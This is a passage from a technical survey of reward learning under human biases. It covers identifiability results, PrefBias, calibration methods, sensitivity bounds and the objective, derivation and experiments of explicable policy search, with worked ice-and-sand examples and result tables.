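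Other ambiguities in reward learning do less harm. Adding a constant to a reward function or doubling it does not change which behaviour is best, and watching an optimal person in enough different environments removes most of the remaining ambiguity. If the person's rationality is unknown, watching her in more environments may not help, because her biases may differ in each. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem from earlier work on corrupted rewards, which shows that for any policy the agent follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward function. If the data rule out no reward function, that one could be the true one.

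### Why simple explanations do not help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not exclude a planner that ignores the reward, even though such a planner looks contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour. A program for the pair therefore needs only a short addition to become a program for the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
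2. The contrived pair consists of the behaviour plus a short instruction to output it regardless of the reward. Another such pair gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and its planner takes the highest immediate reward.
3. Both of these pairs are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be.

A learner that prefers simplicity would choose a false explanation of a person's behaviour if the true one is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the true one is more complex. A faithful account of a person would have to include many details, such as how an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for goods, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle which of her choices count as mistakes, and people disagree about that. The argument also depends on the programming language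 used to measure complexity, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character.

A further result does not depend on the claim about complexity. If a planner and a reward function together fit a person's behaviour, so do the opposite reward function and a planner that minimises where the first one maximised. The second pair adds only two minus signs, so a learner cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about rewards or rationality, which it cannot get from observation alone. They think people rely on shared assumptions of this kind whenever they judge that someone else has made a mistake.

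### Does it help to know how the person reasons?

Gong and Zhang reply that Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies only when the computation is unknown. The proof redefines the computation to suit each reward function, which is not possible in GeReL because it fixes the computation in advance and learns only r_H and T_H. Gong and Zhang concede that several solutions may still fit and that having to learn T_H makes this worse.

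They are right about the proof, but a similar proof works without changing the computation. Suppose a person plans perfectly and her reward depends only on the state, as in GeReL. Take any non-constant reward function, and call its best state g and its worst state b. Suppose she believes that the action she takes in each state always leads to g and that every other action leads to b. Whatever she does is then optimal given her beliefs. An unrestricted belief can therefore make almost any reward function fit her behaviour, just as an unrestricted planner can.

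The person's behaviour would not rule out such a belief, although nobody holds it and a prior that keeps T_H close to the truth would exclude it. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a similar problem in practice. If the learner has data from only one task, it may infer that the person thinks every action leads straight to the target.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a more natural example. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. If she wants his money, she must have gone by the odds and concluded that he doesn't have the tens. If she wants to charm him by losing, she must have taken his confidence as a sign that he does. Calling is the best choice given her belief in both cases, yet the two reward functions are exact opposites.

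We could watch Alice in a hand where she knows Bob's cards. A fixed computation makes this test possible because it limits how her behaviour can change when her beliefs change. With an unrestricted planner, she could want money in one hand and still call for any reason in the next. So if the assumed formula is correct, we might be able to tell her bias apart from what she wants with the right data, which no data would allow if her planner were unrestricted.

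### What comparisons reveal if surprise lowers the score

PrefBias scores a trajectory by the sum of r(s, a) + log T_H(s′ | s, a) over its steps. The following derivation uses only this formula and assumes unlimited answers, a finite number of states and clips of equal length. It leaves out how likely the person thinks each starting state is.

The share of answers in favour of one clip reveals the difference between the two scores. By comparing single steps, the learner can therefore find

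G(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + log T_H(s′ | s, a) + c

where c is an unknown constant, the same for every step. Suppose that the clips show every next state the person considers possible. Taking exponentials and adding them up over the next states gives

Σ exp G(s, a, s′) = exp(r(s, a) + c) · Σ T_H(s′ | s, a) = exp(r(s, a) + c)

because probabilities add up to 1. The logarithm of this sum is r(s, a) + c, and subtracting it from G leaves log T_H. The learner thus recovers the belief exactly and the reward up to a common constant, without a prior.

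The result changes if the clips show only what really happens. Suppose a robot can step onto ice or sand. The sand has a reward of 0 and the observer is sure it is safe, so a step on sand scores 0. The ice is in fact safe too, so every clip of it shows a safe step. Three different observers would then give the same answers.

| Reward for stepping on ice | Believed chance of a slip | Score of a safe step on ice | Chance of choosing it over sand | Chance of choosing a slip over sand |
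|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (indifferent) | 1 in 2 | −0.69 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| −0.69 (dislikes ice) | None | −0.69 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.69 (likes ice) | 3 in 4 | −0.69 | 1/3 | 0.6 |

In general, if p is the probability she gives to a safe step, any p fits her answers as long as r = −0.69 − ln p. Since p cannot exceed 1, the answers show that she does not dislike ice by more than 0.69, but not whether she likes it. The choice between these explanations therefore depends on the prior. PrefBias starts from the assumption that T_H matches the true dynamics, which in this example favours the second row. It would then assign a penalty on ice to an observer who is indifferent to ice but fears a slip.

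A clip of a slip would separate the three, as the last column shows. The real robot never slips, so the designer would have to simulate or stage one. The derivation also assumes the person ignores how much she dislikes the slip itself, because r depends on the state and the action but not on the outcome. If her reward depends on the outcome too, she may reject the clip because slips bother her or because she thinks they don't happen, and the learner cannot distinguish these reasons using single steps. Asking which clip she expected, rather than which she prefers, might reduce this problem.

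In Gong's corridor experiment, PrefBias did learn to cross the ice, possibly because it models the believed next position as a normal distribution and so doesn't need to see every outcome. Suppose the same action sometimes ends where the observer most expected and sometimes 0.2 metres away. If she believes the standard deviation is 0.1 metres, the second outcome scores 2 lower than the first, but if she believes it is 0.5 metres, the second scores only 0.08 lower. PrefBias can infer the standard deviation from this difference, and the standard deviation determines how much of the total score comes from the belief. The assumed shape of the distribution can therefore make up for the missing clips, but not if the action always has the same outcome.

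If people judge decisions by regret, showing them a slip would not help, because their score doesn't depend on what happens after the decision. The designer can change the task instead. In the earlier example of ice and sand, a fear of falling and a penalty on each cell of ice explained the same answers. But on the map with a single cell of ice, a person with the fear would choose the sand 99.8% of the time, and a person who dislikes ice would choose it 18% of the time. A few answers on that map would be enough to tell them apart, as long as the designer has guessed correctly that the fear doesn't depend on the number of ice cells.

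### Assuming the form of the bias

A designer who cannot obtain such clips has to make an assumption instead. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) assume they know which biases a person may have, but not whether she has them or how strongly. They allow for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. Someone with this bias may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 comes.

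Their simulated people walk through a small town in search of lunch. One takes a longer route to the vegetarian café that avoids a doughnut shop. She may know that she would give in to temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop that she wrongly thought was open. The learner calculates a joint probability for every combination of preferences, beliefs and biases on a grid of values. It can therefore infer that she likes noodles if she thought the shop was open, and infer nothing about noodles if she didn't. GeReL's independent distributions cannot represent this kind of link between a preference and a belief.

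In another test, a fictional person chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, since temptation could explain the two doughnuts. A learner that didn't account for temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 human judges who saw the same three walks, 54% chose the café, with a margin of 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split. Even clear agreement would only have shown that the learner makes the same assumptions as people, because the fictional walker had no true preference to check against.

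Evans and colleagues' learner also estimates how consistently a person picks the better option. Reward learners often represent this consistency, called the rationality level, as a factor β that multiplies the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. They can infer only the product of β and the reward from a person's answers, so a careful person with weak preferences looks the same as a careless one with strong preferences. This is usually harmless because the ranking of the options does not change.

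The value of β matters more when the score also contains a belief. Suppose an observer is indifferent to an action, thinks it has two possible outcomes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and answers with β = 0.5. Multiplying her scores by β and taking exponentials gives the square roots of these probabilities, 0.89 and 0.45, which add up to 1.34. A learner that assumes β = 1 takes the logarithm of this sum and infers that she likes the action 0.29 more than one with a certain outcome. It also infers that she gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The derivation above therefore needs a known β even if the clips show every outcome.

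A learner that only has to predict a person's answers doesn't need to separate their bias from what they want. It can treat the bias as an extra hidden reward, which is log T_H in the PrefBias formula. Explicable policy search does something similar when it fits a single function u_H to what people expect. But when a belief changes, as with the gritted ice, the learner cannot identify which part of the score to remove.

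### Calibrating on a task with a known reward

Reddy and colleagues remove one of the unknowns by first having their learner observe a person doing tasks with known reward functions. The learner finds the belief T_H under which her actions would be close to optimal, then uses it to infer her reward function in a new task. They note that the method could in principle learn T_H and the reward function together, but that this usually made it too hard to find the right belief.

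In simulations on a seven-by-seven grid, a person misunderstood the controls, for example by thinking that "left" moved her down. Estimates of what she believed the controls did became more accurate as the number of known tasks increased. Her belief was much easier to estimate when the confusion was the same everywhere than when it changed from place to place. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method recovered accurate rewards when it used the estimated belief, but failed when it assumed that she understood the controls. A version of SERD that learned the reward and the belief together did better than chance but much worse than estimating the belief first and then the reward.

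Twelve people then played a spacecraft-landing game. They played as if they underestimated gravity, and the learner found that a slower version of the game explained their actions better than the real one. For each command, the system worked out where the player would expect the craft to end up in the slower version and chose the action that would get it there in the real one. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (p < 0.0001 for both).

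The improvement shows that the estimate was useful, but not that players believed the game was slower. Someone who knows how fast the craft falls but reacts too late will also play as if it fell more slowly. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may plan with a simplified model because the real one is too demanding. The distinction hardly matters for assisting players, but it would matter to a designer who wanted to correct a false belief by explaining the physics.

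A calibration task also needs a reward that the person adopts. Instructions can state the aim of a game, although a player may still care about a graceful landing. Telling an observer of a household robot to care only about speed does not ensure that she will.

### Learning how the person plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, train a neural network to learn the whole planner. They assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and they need a further assumption to rule out the planner that minimises the opposite reward. One of their methods learns the planner from tasks with known rewards and then keeps it fixed. The other starts with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. This second method assumes that the person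 is close to optimal, without specifying how their planning differs from optimal.

They tested both on 14-by-14 mazes with twelve simulated people. Six always took what they considered the best action. One of these planned optimally, three were short-sighted or discounted hyperbolically, and two misjudged how reliably their moves worked. The other six planned in the same ways but chose their actions noisily. The table averages the published results over each group. A score of 100 means that an agent planning with the rewards it had inferred earned the highest possible true reward.

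| How the learner models the person | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87 | 47 |
| Network trained to be noisily rational | 75 | 85 |
| Network that learned from known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Network that started near optimal, then adjusted | 87 | 86 |
| Network that adjusted from a random start | 3 | 3 |
| Exact calculation of near-optimal planning | 96 | 48 |

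The network with the random start shows the impossibility result in practice. It predicted the optimal person's actions in new mazes correctly 72% of the time, more often than any other learner, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. A designer who chose among the six learners by the accuracy of their predictions would have picked the one that was worst at inferring rewards.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the bias was smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network. This was true for people whose choices had no noise. When choices were noisy, the exact planner did badly because it modelled choices as near-perfect, and both learned planners did much better. For people who misjudged how reliably their moves worked, the bias closest to a false T_H, learning the planner improved on the better of the two fixed networks by at most about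 two points. The methods also used 8,000 complete policies, each specifying what a person would do everywhere in a maze, so nobody could collect comparable data from a real observer.

### How much harm a slightly wrong model does

All of these assumptions will be somewhat wrong about real people. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They study demonstrations and measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one.

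In the worst case, a small error in the model of a person's behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of recorded continuous actions, Hong and colleagues construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. Her behaviour differs from the model only at the recorded actions. If she chose a throttle setting of 0.700, for instance, she might be drawn to that exact setting, but not to 0.699 or 0.701, for reasons unrelated to her reward. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely.

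Under a further condition, they prove that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average divergence between the policies

Here c measures how sharply the logarithm of an action's probability curves as the reward parameters change. The condition requires c to be above zero for both the real and the assumed policy. Roughly, this means that making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

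For a false belief about the dynamics, they also bound the divergence by

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² · Δ

where Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and the assumed probabilities for any state and action. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the factor in front of Δ is 800. If the person thinks a slip has a probability of 0.51 and the learner assumes 0.50, Δ is 0.02 and the bound is 16. A divergence of 16 would mean that the model typically underestimates the probability of her actions by a factor of about nine million. The bound thus guarantees that the error vanishes as the model improves, but it says little about how large the error is for a realistic model.

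The experiments are more encouraging. In three grid worlds where 30% of moves went astray, a simulated person underestimated this share, and the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the policy. Ten people played the spacecraft game, and many crashed because they did not allow for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, then gave the learner models that mixed near-optimal play with this human policy. The inferred reward became steadily more accurate as the human policy's share increased. However, each model was a direct step towards the human policy, which may not be true of a researcher's successive guesses. The reward also had only one unknown number, the position of the landing pad.

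A large error in the learner's model of the person can do much more damage than the bias itself. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared learners that knew a simulated person's bias with learners that always assumed noisy rationality. The loss from the wrong assumption was much larger than the differences in loss between biases. In one of their examples, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because she cannot see a better one further away. A learner that assumes she saw both infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

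Small errors can also have large effects if people judge clips by the PrefBias formula, where the ratio between two probabilities matters more than the difference. Suppose an observer thinks the robot falls once in 1,000 steps, the learner assumes once in 10,000, and a clip shows a fall. The probabilities differ by less than 0.001, but the learner overestimates the action's reward by ln 10, or about 2.3, which is enough to change a choice from even odds to ten to one.

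Skalse and Abate have also studied wrong models of the demonstrator in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines misspecification together with partial identifiability. Hong and colleagues had kept the two problems apart by assuming that the data determine a single reward function, and they suggested studying both together in future work. That assumption matters in the ice example, where a learner that has to estimate the belief as well as the reward can move from "dislikes ice" to "expects a slip" without changing the probability of any answer. In that direction c is zero, so the bound no longer limits the error.

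## How does explicable policy search use biased comparisons?

Explicable policy search uses a surrogate reward, u_H, that combines an observer's wishes with her beliefs, including mistaken ones. If she avoids ice, for example, the method works without distinguishing whether she dislikes it or expects a slip. The agent weighs u_H against the engineered reward r_A, so a mistaken expectation affects its behaviour without fully determining it.

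The 2021 workshop paper, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, presents the method as a response to human biases in T_H and r_H. It warns that biased feedback can lead an agent away from its designer's purpose, with severe consequences. In the 2022 paper, Gong and Zhang mainly use the more neutral term "model differences", which suits the method because it cannot determine which of two reward functions is right.

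Besides noisy rationality, the paper assumes that T_H doesn't easily change while the observer watches the agent. It describes this assumption as reasonable for ingrained biases but not for an observer who merely lacks a piece of information, because she may learn it. Yet the observer in the paper's own example, who doesn't know about the wind, seems to be merely missing information.

### The objective

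The agent searches for the policy that maximises

expected total of r_A − λ · KL(p_A ‖ p_H)

Here p_A(τ) is the probability that the agent produces the trajectory τ when it follows its policy under the true dynamics. The observer's probability for the same trajectory, p_H(τ), follows from π_H and T_H. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the two:

KL(p_A ‖ p_H) = average over the agent's trajectories of [log p_A(τ) − log p_H(τ)]

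The explicability score is minus this divergence, so its maximum is 0. If an observer expects a robot to pass a table on the left 60% of the time and on the right 40%, a robot that matches these frequencies has a divergence of 0. The divergence is ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51, for a robot that always passes on the left and about 0.92 for one that always passes on the right.

Gong and Zhang first consider a simpler score, the average of p_H over the agent's trajectories. This score would favour a robot that always passes on the left (0.6) over one that matches her expectations (0.52). They reject it because they want each trajectory to occur exactly as often as she expects. This makes sense for someone who watches the robot every day. The simpler score may be better for an observer who sees a single trip, since she couldn't tell from one pass on the left that the robot always passes there.

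KL(p_A ‖ p_H) averages over the agent's trajectories, so it penalizes the agent heavily for doing things she hardly expects and much less for leaving out things she does expect. The opposite order, KL(p_H ‖ p_A), would average over her expectations. In the ice and sand example, she gives some probability to the robot taking the ice and falling, but under the true dynamics it can't fall there, so the divergence would be infinite for every policy and could not rank them. With KL(p_A ‖ p_H), both parts of the objective are also averages over the agent's own trajectories, which it can sample by acting.

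This order has a similar problem when the agent does something that the observer thinks impossible, because the logarithm of p_H is then minus infinity. If she were certain that the robot would fall on the ice, it would never cross, whatever the reward, for any λ above zero. If the drone's observer were certain that the air was still, every flight through a gale might have a probability of zero, and the score could not distinguish the curve from the zigzag. In the implementation, the designer sets a lower limit on the learned score, which keeps the penalty finite, but the size of the penalty then depends on that limit and not on the observer's beliefs.

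### How λ decides between ice and sand

In the earlier two-route example, the ice returns 6 and the sand 2, but the observer values the ice at −4 because she thinks half of all crossings end in a fall. If she is noisily rational, her log-odds of expecting the ice are −4 − 2 = −6. She also gives the robot only an even chance of crossing safely once it is on the ice, which adds ln ½ ≈ −0.69. She therefore assigns a safe trip over the ice a log-probability 6.69 lower than that of the sand trip.

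The best trade-off has a known form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives it for language models that start from a pretrained distribution. The optimum multiplies the probability of each output under that distribution by exp(reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for whole trajectories, by rewriting the objective as a constant minus the weighted divergence from this optimum. With λ as the weight and R(τ) as the total engineered reward, it becomes

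p_A(τ) ∝ p_H(τ) · exp(R(τ)/λ)

An agent can reach this optimum only if it can choose freely among trajectories. The robot can do so here, since each route has just one real outcome. Its log-odds of taking the ice are then

(6 − 2)/λ − 6 − 0.69 = 4/λ − 6.69

| λ | Log-odds of ice | Chance of taking the ice | Average return | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.79 | 5.15 | 4.75 |
| 1 | −2.69 | 0.06 | 2.25 | 0.19 |
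| 2 | −4.69 | 0.01 | 2.04 | 0.01 |

The two routes are equally likely at a λ of about 0.6. Doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 turns a robot that usually ignores her expectation into one that almost always follows it. These values depend on the units of r_A. If the designer multiplied every engineered reward by ten, the task would not change, but λ would have to be ten times as large to produce the same behaviour. Gong and Zhang tune λ by hand for each task and leave automatic tuning to future work.

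If the observer knew that the ice was safe, her expectation would favour it by 4, and a safe crossing would not surprise her. The log-odds would then be 4/λ + 4, so the robot would take the ice at least 98% of the time at any λ. Respecting an accurate observer's expectations therefore sacrifices almost no performance. Gong notes that the method reduces to standard reinforcement learning when the observer's belief and reward function match the agent's.

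The −6 reflects her view of the decision, and the −0.69 reflects her surprise at the outcome. Explicable policy search includes both, whereas GeReL models only her judgement of decisions, and in PrefBias a false belief matters only through surprise. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) uses a similar objective, in which λ trades the agent's return against closeness to an earlier policy. Both policies in that paper operate under the same dynamics, so the transition probabilities cancel. Here, the observer and the robot have different dynamics, so the −0.69 remains.

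### One learned score instead of two models

The probability of a trajectory is a product with a transition probability and an action probability for every step. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The starting state drops out because both models share the same starting distribution, which leaves

−KL(p_A ‖ p_H) = average of Σ [log T_H(s′ | s, a) + log π_H(a | s) − log T_A(s′ | s, a) − log π(a | s)]

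A learner could estimate T_H and π_H separately, but Gong and Zhang consider this inefficient and unnecessary, because the formula only ever uses their sum. They define the surrogate reward as

u_H = log T_H(s′ | s, a) + log π_H(a | s)

The two remaining terms, averaged with their minus signs, are entropies, which measure how unpredictable something is. With a discount factor, the agent's objective becomes the average of

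Σ γᵗ [r_A + λ · (u_H + H(T_A) + H(π))]

The surrogate reward u_H rewards the agent for actions and outcomes that the observer expects, and the policy entropy H(π) rewards it for varying its actions. At λ = 0.5, the robot takes the ice 79% of the time. Without the entropy term it would always take the ice, because the ice is worth 6 − 0.5 · 6.69, or about 2.7, and the sand is worth only 2. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning algorithms include the same term to encourage exploration, but here it follows from the definition of explicability.

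The environment entropy H(T_A) rewards the agent for being in places where the next state is hard to predict. Gong and Zhang explain that the agent's choice of action matters less there, so its trajectory may match what the observer expects even if its policy doesn't.

The environment entropy alone would reward a drone for seeking turbulence, but the log T_H term in u_H offsets this. If a gust pushes the drone left or right with equal probability and the observer knows this, either outcome lowers u_H by 0.69 and the environment entropy adds 0.69 back. If the observer thinks each push has a probability of 1%, either outcome lowers u_H by 4.61 but the entropy still adds only 0.69, leaving a net penalty of 3.91. For any step, the two terms sum to the negative of the divergence between T_A and T_H, so their sum is never positive. The agent therefore has no net preference for randomness but avoids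 places where the observer is wrong about what will happen. Without the environment entropy in the objective, the agent would avoid even randomness that the observer fully expects.

Gong and Zhang acknowledge that using a discount factor is an approximation, because the divergence has none. With γ = 0.99, a surprise at step 100 counts for 37% as much as the same surprise at the start. The derivation also assumes that the observer can see the states and the actions. Someone watching a drone, for example, sees where it goes but not the commands to its rotors. Gong and Zhang say that in such cases only the visible part should count, which would mean adding up the probabilities of all the commands that could have produced each movement.

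### The training loop

The algorithm alternates between acting, asking and training, much as PrefBias does.

1. The agent acts under its present policy, and a neural network learns from the records to predict the next state. The network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, which the learner needs for the environment entropy.
2. The system selects pairs of segments from the records, favouring those whose answers it is least certain about, and asks the observer which segment in each pair she expected more.
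3. Another network fits u_H to her answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula and the cross-entropy loss. The algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 until she has seen a set number of pairs.
4. Once enough data has accumulated, soft actor-critic (SAC) trains the policy on r_A plus the weighted surrogate and entropies. SAC is a maximum entropy algorithm, so it already handles the policy entropy.

The network for u_H has two hidden layers of 256 units. Gong and Zhang clip its output to a fixed range and then normalise it to make policy search easier.

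The segments all come from the agent's own behaviour, so the observer never compares clips of falls on the ice. This suits the chosen form of the divergence, which needs p_H only for trajectories that the agent produces. But as the policy changes, the agent reaches new states, where u_H is a guess until the observer has judged new clips.

The formula also assumes that people's choices reflect how much more likely one segment is than another. In the ice and sand example, she should choose the sand trip about 99.9% of the time. A hundred comparisons would probably all favour the sand, but they often would too if the gap in log-probability were 5 or 10 instead of 6.69. Yet at λ = 0.5 the robot would take the ice 95% of the time with a gap of 5 and 12% with a gap of 10. Her answers would show that she doesn't expect the ice, but little about how unlikely she finds it. Including moderately surprising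 segments in the pairs would help measure the gap in smaller steps.

The environment entropy may be hard to estimate as well. Gong and Zhang train the dynamics network on the squared error of its predictions. Squared error alone trains the network to predict an accurate mean but not an accurate standard deviation, and the entropy of a normal distribution depends only on the standard deviation. A loss based on the probability of the observed next state would fit both.

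### Is there exactly one surrogate?

Proposition 1 in the 2022 paper claims that exactly one function u_H makes p_H(τ) proportional to the exponential of its sum over the trajectory. The proof compares this sum with the logarithm of p_H:

Σ u_H(s, a) = Σ log T_H(s′ | s, a) + Σ log π_H(a | s) + C

A trajectory can be a single step, so u_H must equal log T_H + log π_H + C for each step. Over n steps, C would then appear n times on the left and once on the right, so C must be zero.

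The left side of this equation depends only on the state and the action, but log T_H also depends on the next state. If the observer thinks the last step on the ice ends in a fall one time in five, the surrogate for that step should include −0.22 after a safe crossing and −1.61 after a fall, but a function of the state and action can give only one value. This problem doesn't arise in the example above because a one-in-two chance of a fall makes the two values equal. In general, no function of the state and action alone can match the observer's distribution over trajectories if she thinks some outcomes of an action are more likely than others.

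Related work keeps the next state. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent in one environment, such as a simulator, for use in another with different dynamics. They minimise the same kind of divergence, which adds a correction to the reward:

log T_target(s′ | s, a) − log T_source(s′ | s, a)

The correction is zero where the simulator and target have the same dynamics, and it is a large penalty for moves that are possible only in the simulator. In explicable policy search, the real world takes the role of the simulator and T_H takes the role of the target. Eysenbach and colleagues can estimate the correction from transitions recorded in both environments. Gong and Zhang point out that the observer's version of the environment exists only in her mind, so they have to rely on her answers.

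Leaving out the next state is less of a problem for the policy than for the proposition. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that a designer can redistribute the reward for an action among its possible next states without changing the optimal policy, provided the average under the real dynamics stays the same. The agent therefore needs only the average of log T_H over the real outcomes, which depends only on the state and action. Because policy search can do without some of the information in the full surrogate, Gong and Zhang's claim that u_H holds the "necessary and sufficient" information is too strong in saying "necessary".

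However, the comparisons may not lead the learner to this average. Suppose the robot skids half the time on a patch of floor, but the observer thinks it skids one time in ten. The surrogate should include −0.11 when the robot keeps its grip and −2.30 when it skids, which average −1.20. If the observer compares these steps with one she considers certain, the formula predicts that she will choose the patch 47% of the time when the robot keeps its grip and 9% when it skids, or 28% overall. A learner given only the state and action fits a score of −0.93 to that 28%, so it underestimates how unexpected the patch is. Giving the network the next state as an input would avoid this error, and the stored records already contain the next state.

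The proof that u_H is unique relies on comparing trajectories of different lengths. If all segments are equally long, adding a constant c to the score of every step changes no answer. Mixing lengths would not easily solve this, because each extra step normally makes a particular trajectory less probable. The observer would have to favour shorter clips just because less happens in them, and most people would not understand the question that way.

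The constant has no effect if every trip takes the same number of steps. But the ice route takes 4 steps and the sand route 8, so the log-odds of taking the ice become

4/λ − 6.69 − 4c

At λ = 0.5, the robot takes the ice 79% of the time if the constant c is 0, 6% if c is 1, and over 99% if c is −1. All three surrogates fit the observer's answers equally well, but a positive c rewards the robot for every extra step and a negative c penalizes it.

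Gong and Zhang say that finding the unique surrogate could require optimising over all pairs of trajectories, which isn't feasible, so they normalise the learned rewards instead. This selects one surrogate, but not necessarily the right one. If normalising sets the average score to zero, as in the work of Christiano and colleagues, and there are finitely many outcomes, it will usually add a positive constant, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. The constant gives the agent a reason to take longer. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks because the way an episode ends can reveal the goal, and this also makes the constant harmless.

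Normalising can also change the scale of the scores. If it halves u_H, the log-odds become 4/λ − 3.35, and at λ = 1 the robot takes the ice 66% of the time instead of 6%. Adjusting λ can restore the balance between u_H and r_A, but not between u_H and the entropies, because λ multiplies the entropies as well. In the example of the gust that the observer expects, the surrogate would then subtract only 0.35 while the environment entropy still added 0.69, giving the drone an incentive to look for turbulence.

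### Why the surrogate does not show what she wants

A surrogate that merges beliefs and wishes is enough for explicability alone. A second observer might know that the ice is safe but dislike it so much that she values the trip at −4.69. Her log-odds of expecting the ice would be −6.69, the same as the first observer's for a safe crossing. The two would give the same answers about the real trips, and the robot would treat them alike at any λ, which is appropriate if it aims only to avoid surprising them.

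The two observers would respond differently to new information. If the designer convinces both that the robot never slips, the first will begin to expect the ice, with log-odds of 4, while the second will still expect the sand. The learner cannot predict this difference from u_H, so it has to collect new comparisons.

A user may also dislike behaviour that has a high u_H. If she thinks a robot is clumsy, an agent trained only on her expectations would learn to spill her coffee. The engineered reward, r_A, is there to prevent this. Gong adds that r_A probably captures some of what the user wants, which can speed up learning, and may reflect facts about the agent's abilities that she doesn't know. For similar reasons, Gong and Zhang argue that even a perfect estimate of the user's own reward function should not replace the combined one.

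The combined reward gives the designer only one weight, λ, for everything in u_H. Suppose the drone's owner wants a gentler flight than its designer intended and doesn't know about the wind. If the designer raises λ to make the flight gentler, the drone will also fly more as if the air were still. To follow the owner's taste without copying her mistake about the wind, the agent would need separate estimates of r_H and T_H, which her comparisons may not provide.

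## How did explicable policy search perform in its experiments?

Gong and Zhang tested explicable policy search with simulated observers in four navigation tasks and with real people in a driving simulator. In the navigation tasks, the agent followed the observer's expectation when doing so reduced its task performance only slightly, and ignored it when the reduction was large. It is harder to tell how much more explicable the agent's behaviour became, because the published explicability scores do not fit the definition given for them and only 11 people rated the driving.

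### Four maps and three competitors

All four navigation tasks take place on a seven-by-seven map on which the agent can stand anywhere, not just in the centre of a cell. It starts in the upper left corner and chooses a speed and a direction for each move, which random noise then disturbs. The agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, -100 for falling into a pit and -1 for every step. It also receives a positive reward for each move that brings it closer to the goal.

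| Task | Map | True dynamics | Observer's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Goal in the upper right corner, with a pit near the direct route | The agent moves equally reliably everywhere | Near the pit, its movements become erratic and it may fall in |
| D2 | Like D1, but with the pit one block lower, so the agent can pass it on either side | As in D1 | As in D1 |
| D3 | Goal in the lower right corner; an icy route along the top with a pit at its far end, and a sandy route down the left | The agent moves well on ice and easily gets stuck in sand | It slips on ice, may fall into the pit and copes easily with sand |
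| D4 | As in D3 | The agent moves well on ice and slowly on sand | As in D3 |

The simulated observer always had the same reward function as the agent, so these tasks test only false beliefs about the dynamics. Gong and Zhang argue that this omission should not matter, because the surrogate reward u_H can encode differences in reward as well as in beliefs about the dynamics.

They compared their method with three others:

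- SAC, which learned from the engineered reward r_A alone
- Christiano and colleagues' method, which learned from the observer's answers alone and never saw r_A
- policy shaping, which trains one policy on each of these sources and multiplies the two policies' action probabilities

The table gives each method's average return over 100 test runs, measured with r_A, and the standard deviation in brackets.

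| Task | SAC | Explicable policy search | Policy shaping | Answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 97.46 (1.53) | 95.53 (1.88) | 93.91 (3.55) | 74.51 (29.92) |
| D2 | 95.65 (1.98) | 94.07 (2.43) | 95.55 (3.17) | 23.28 (43.71) |
| D3 | 94.47 (2.77) | 96.80 (1.16) | −178.76 (63.88) | −50.76 (56.49) |
| D4 | 93.27 (2.03) | 92.37 (1.80) | 90.11 (14.79) | 26.52 (49.02) |

### Which way the agents went

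In D1 and D2, SAC took the shortest path to the goal, while explicable policy search detoured around the pit. Gong describes this detour as a new behaviour because it matches neither the best path nor the one the observer expected.

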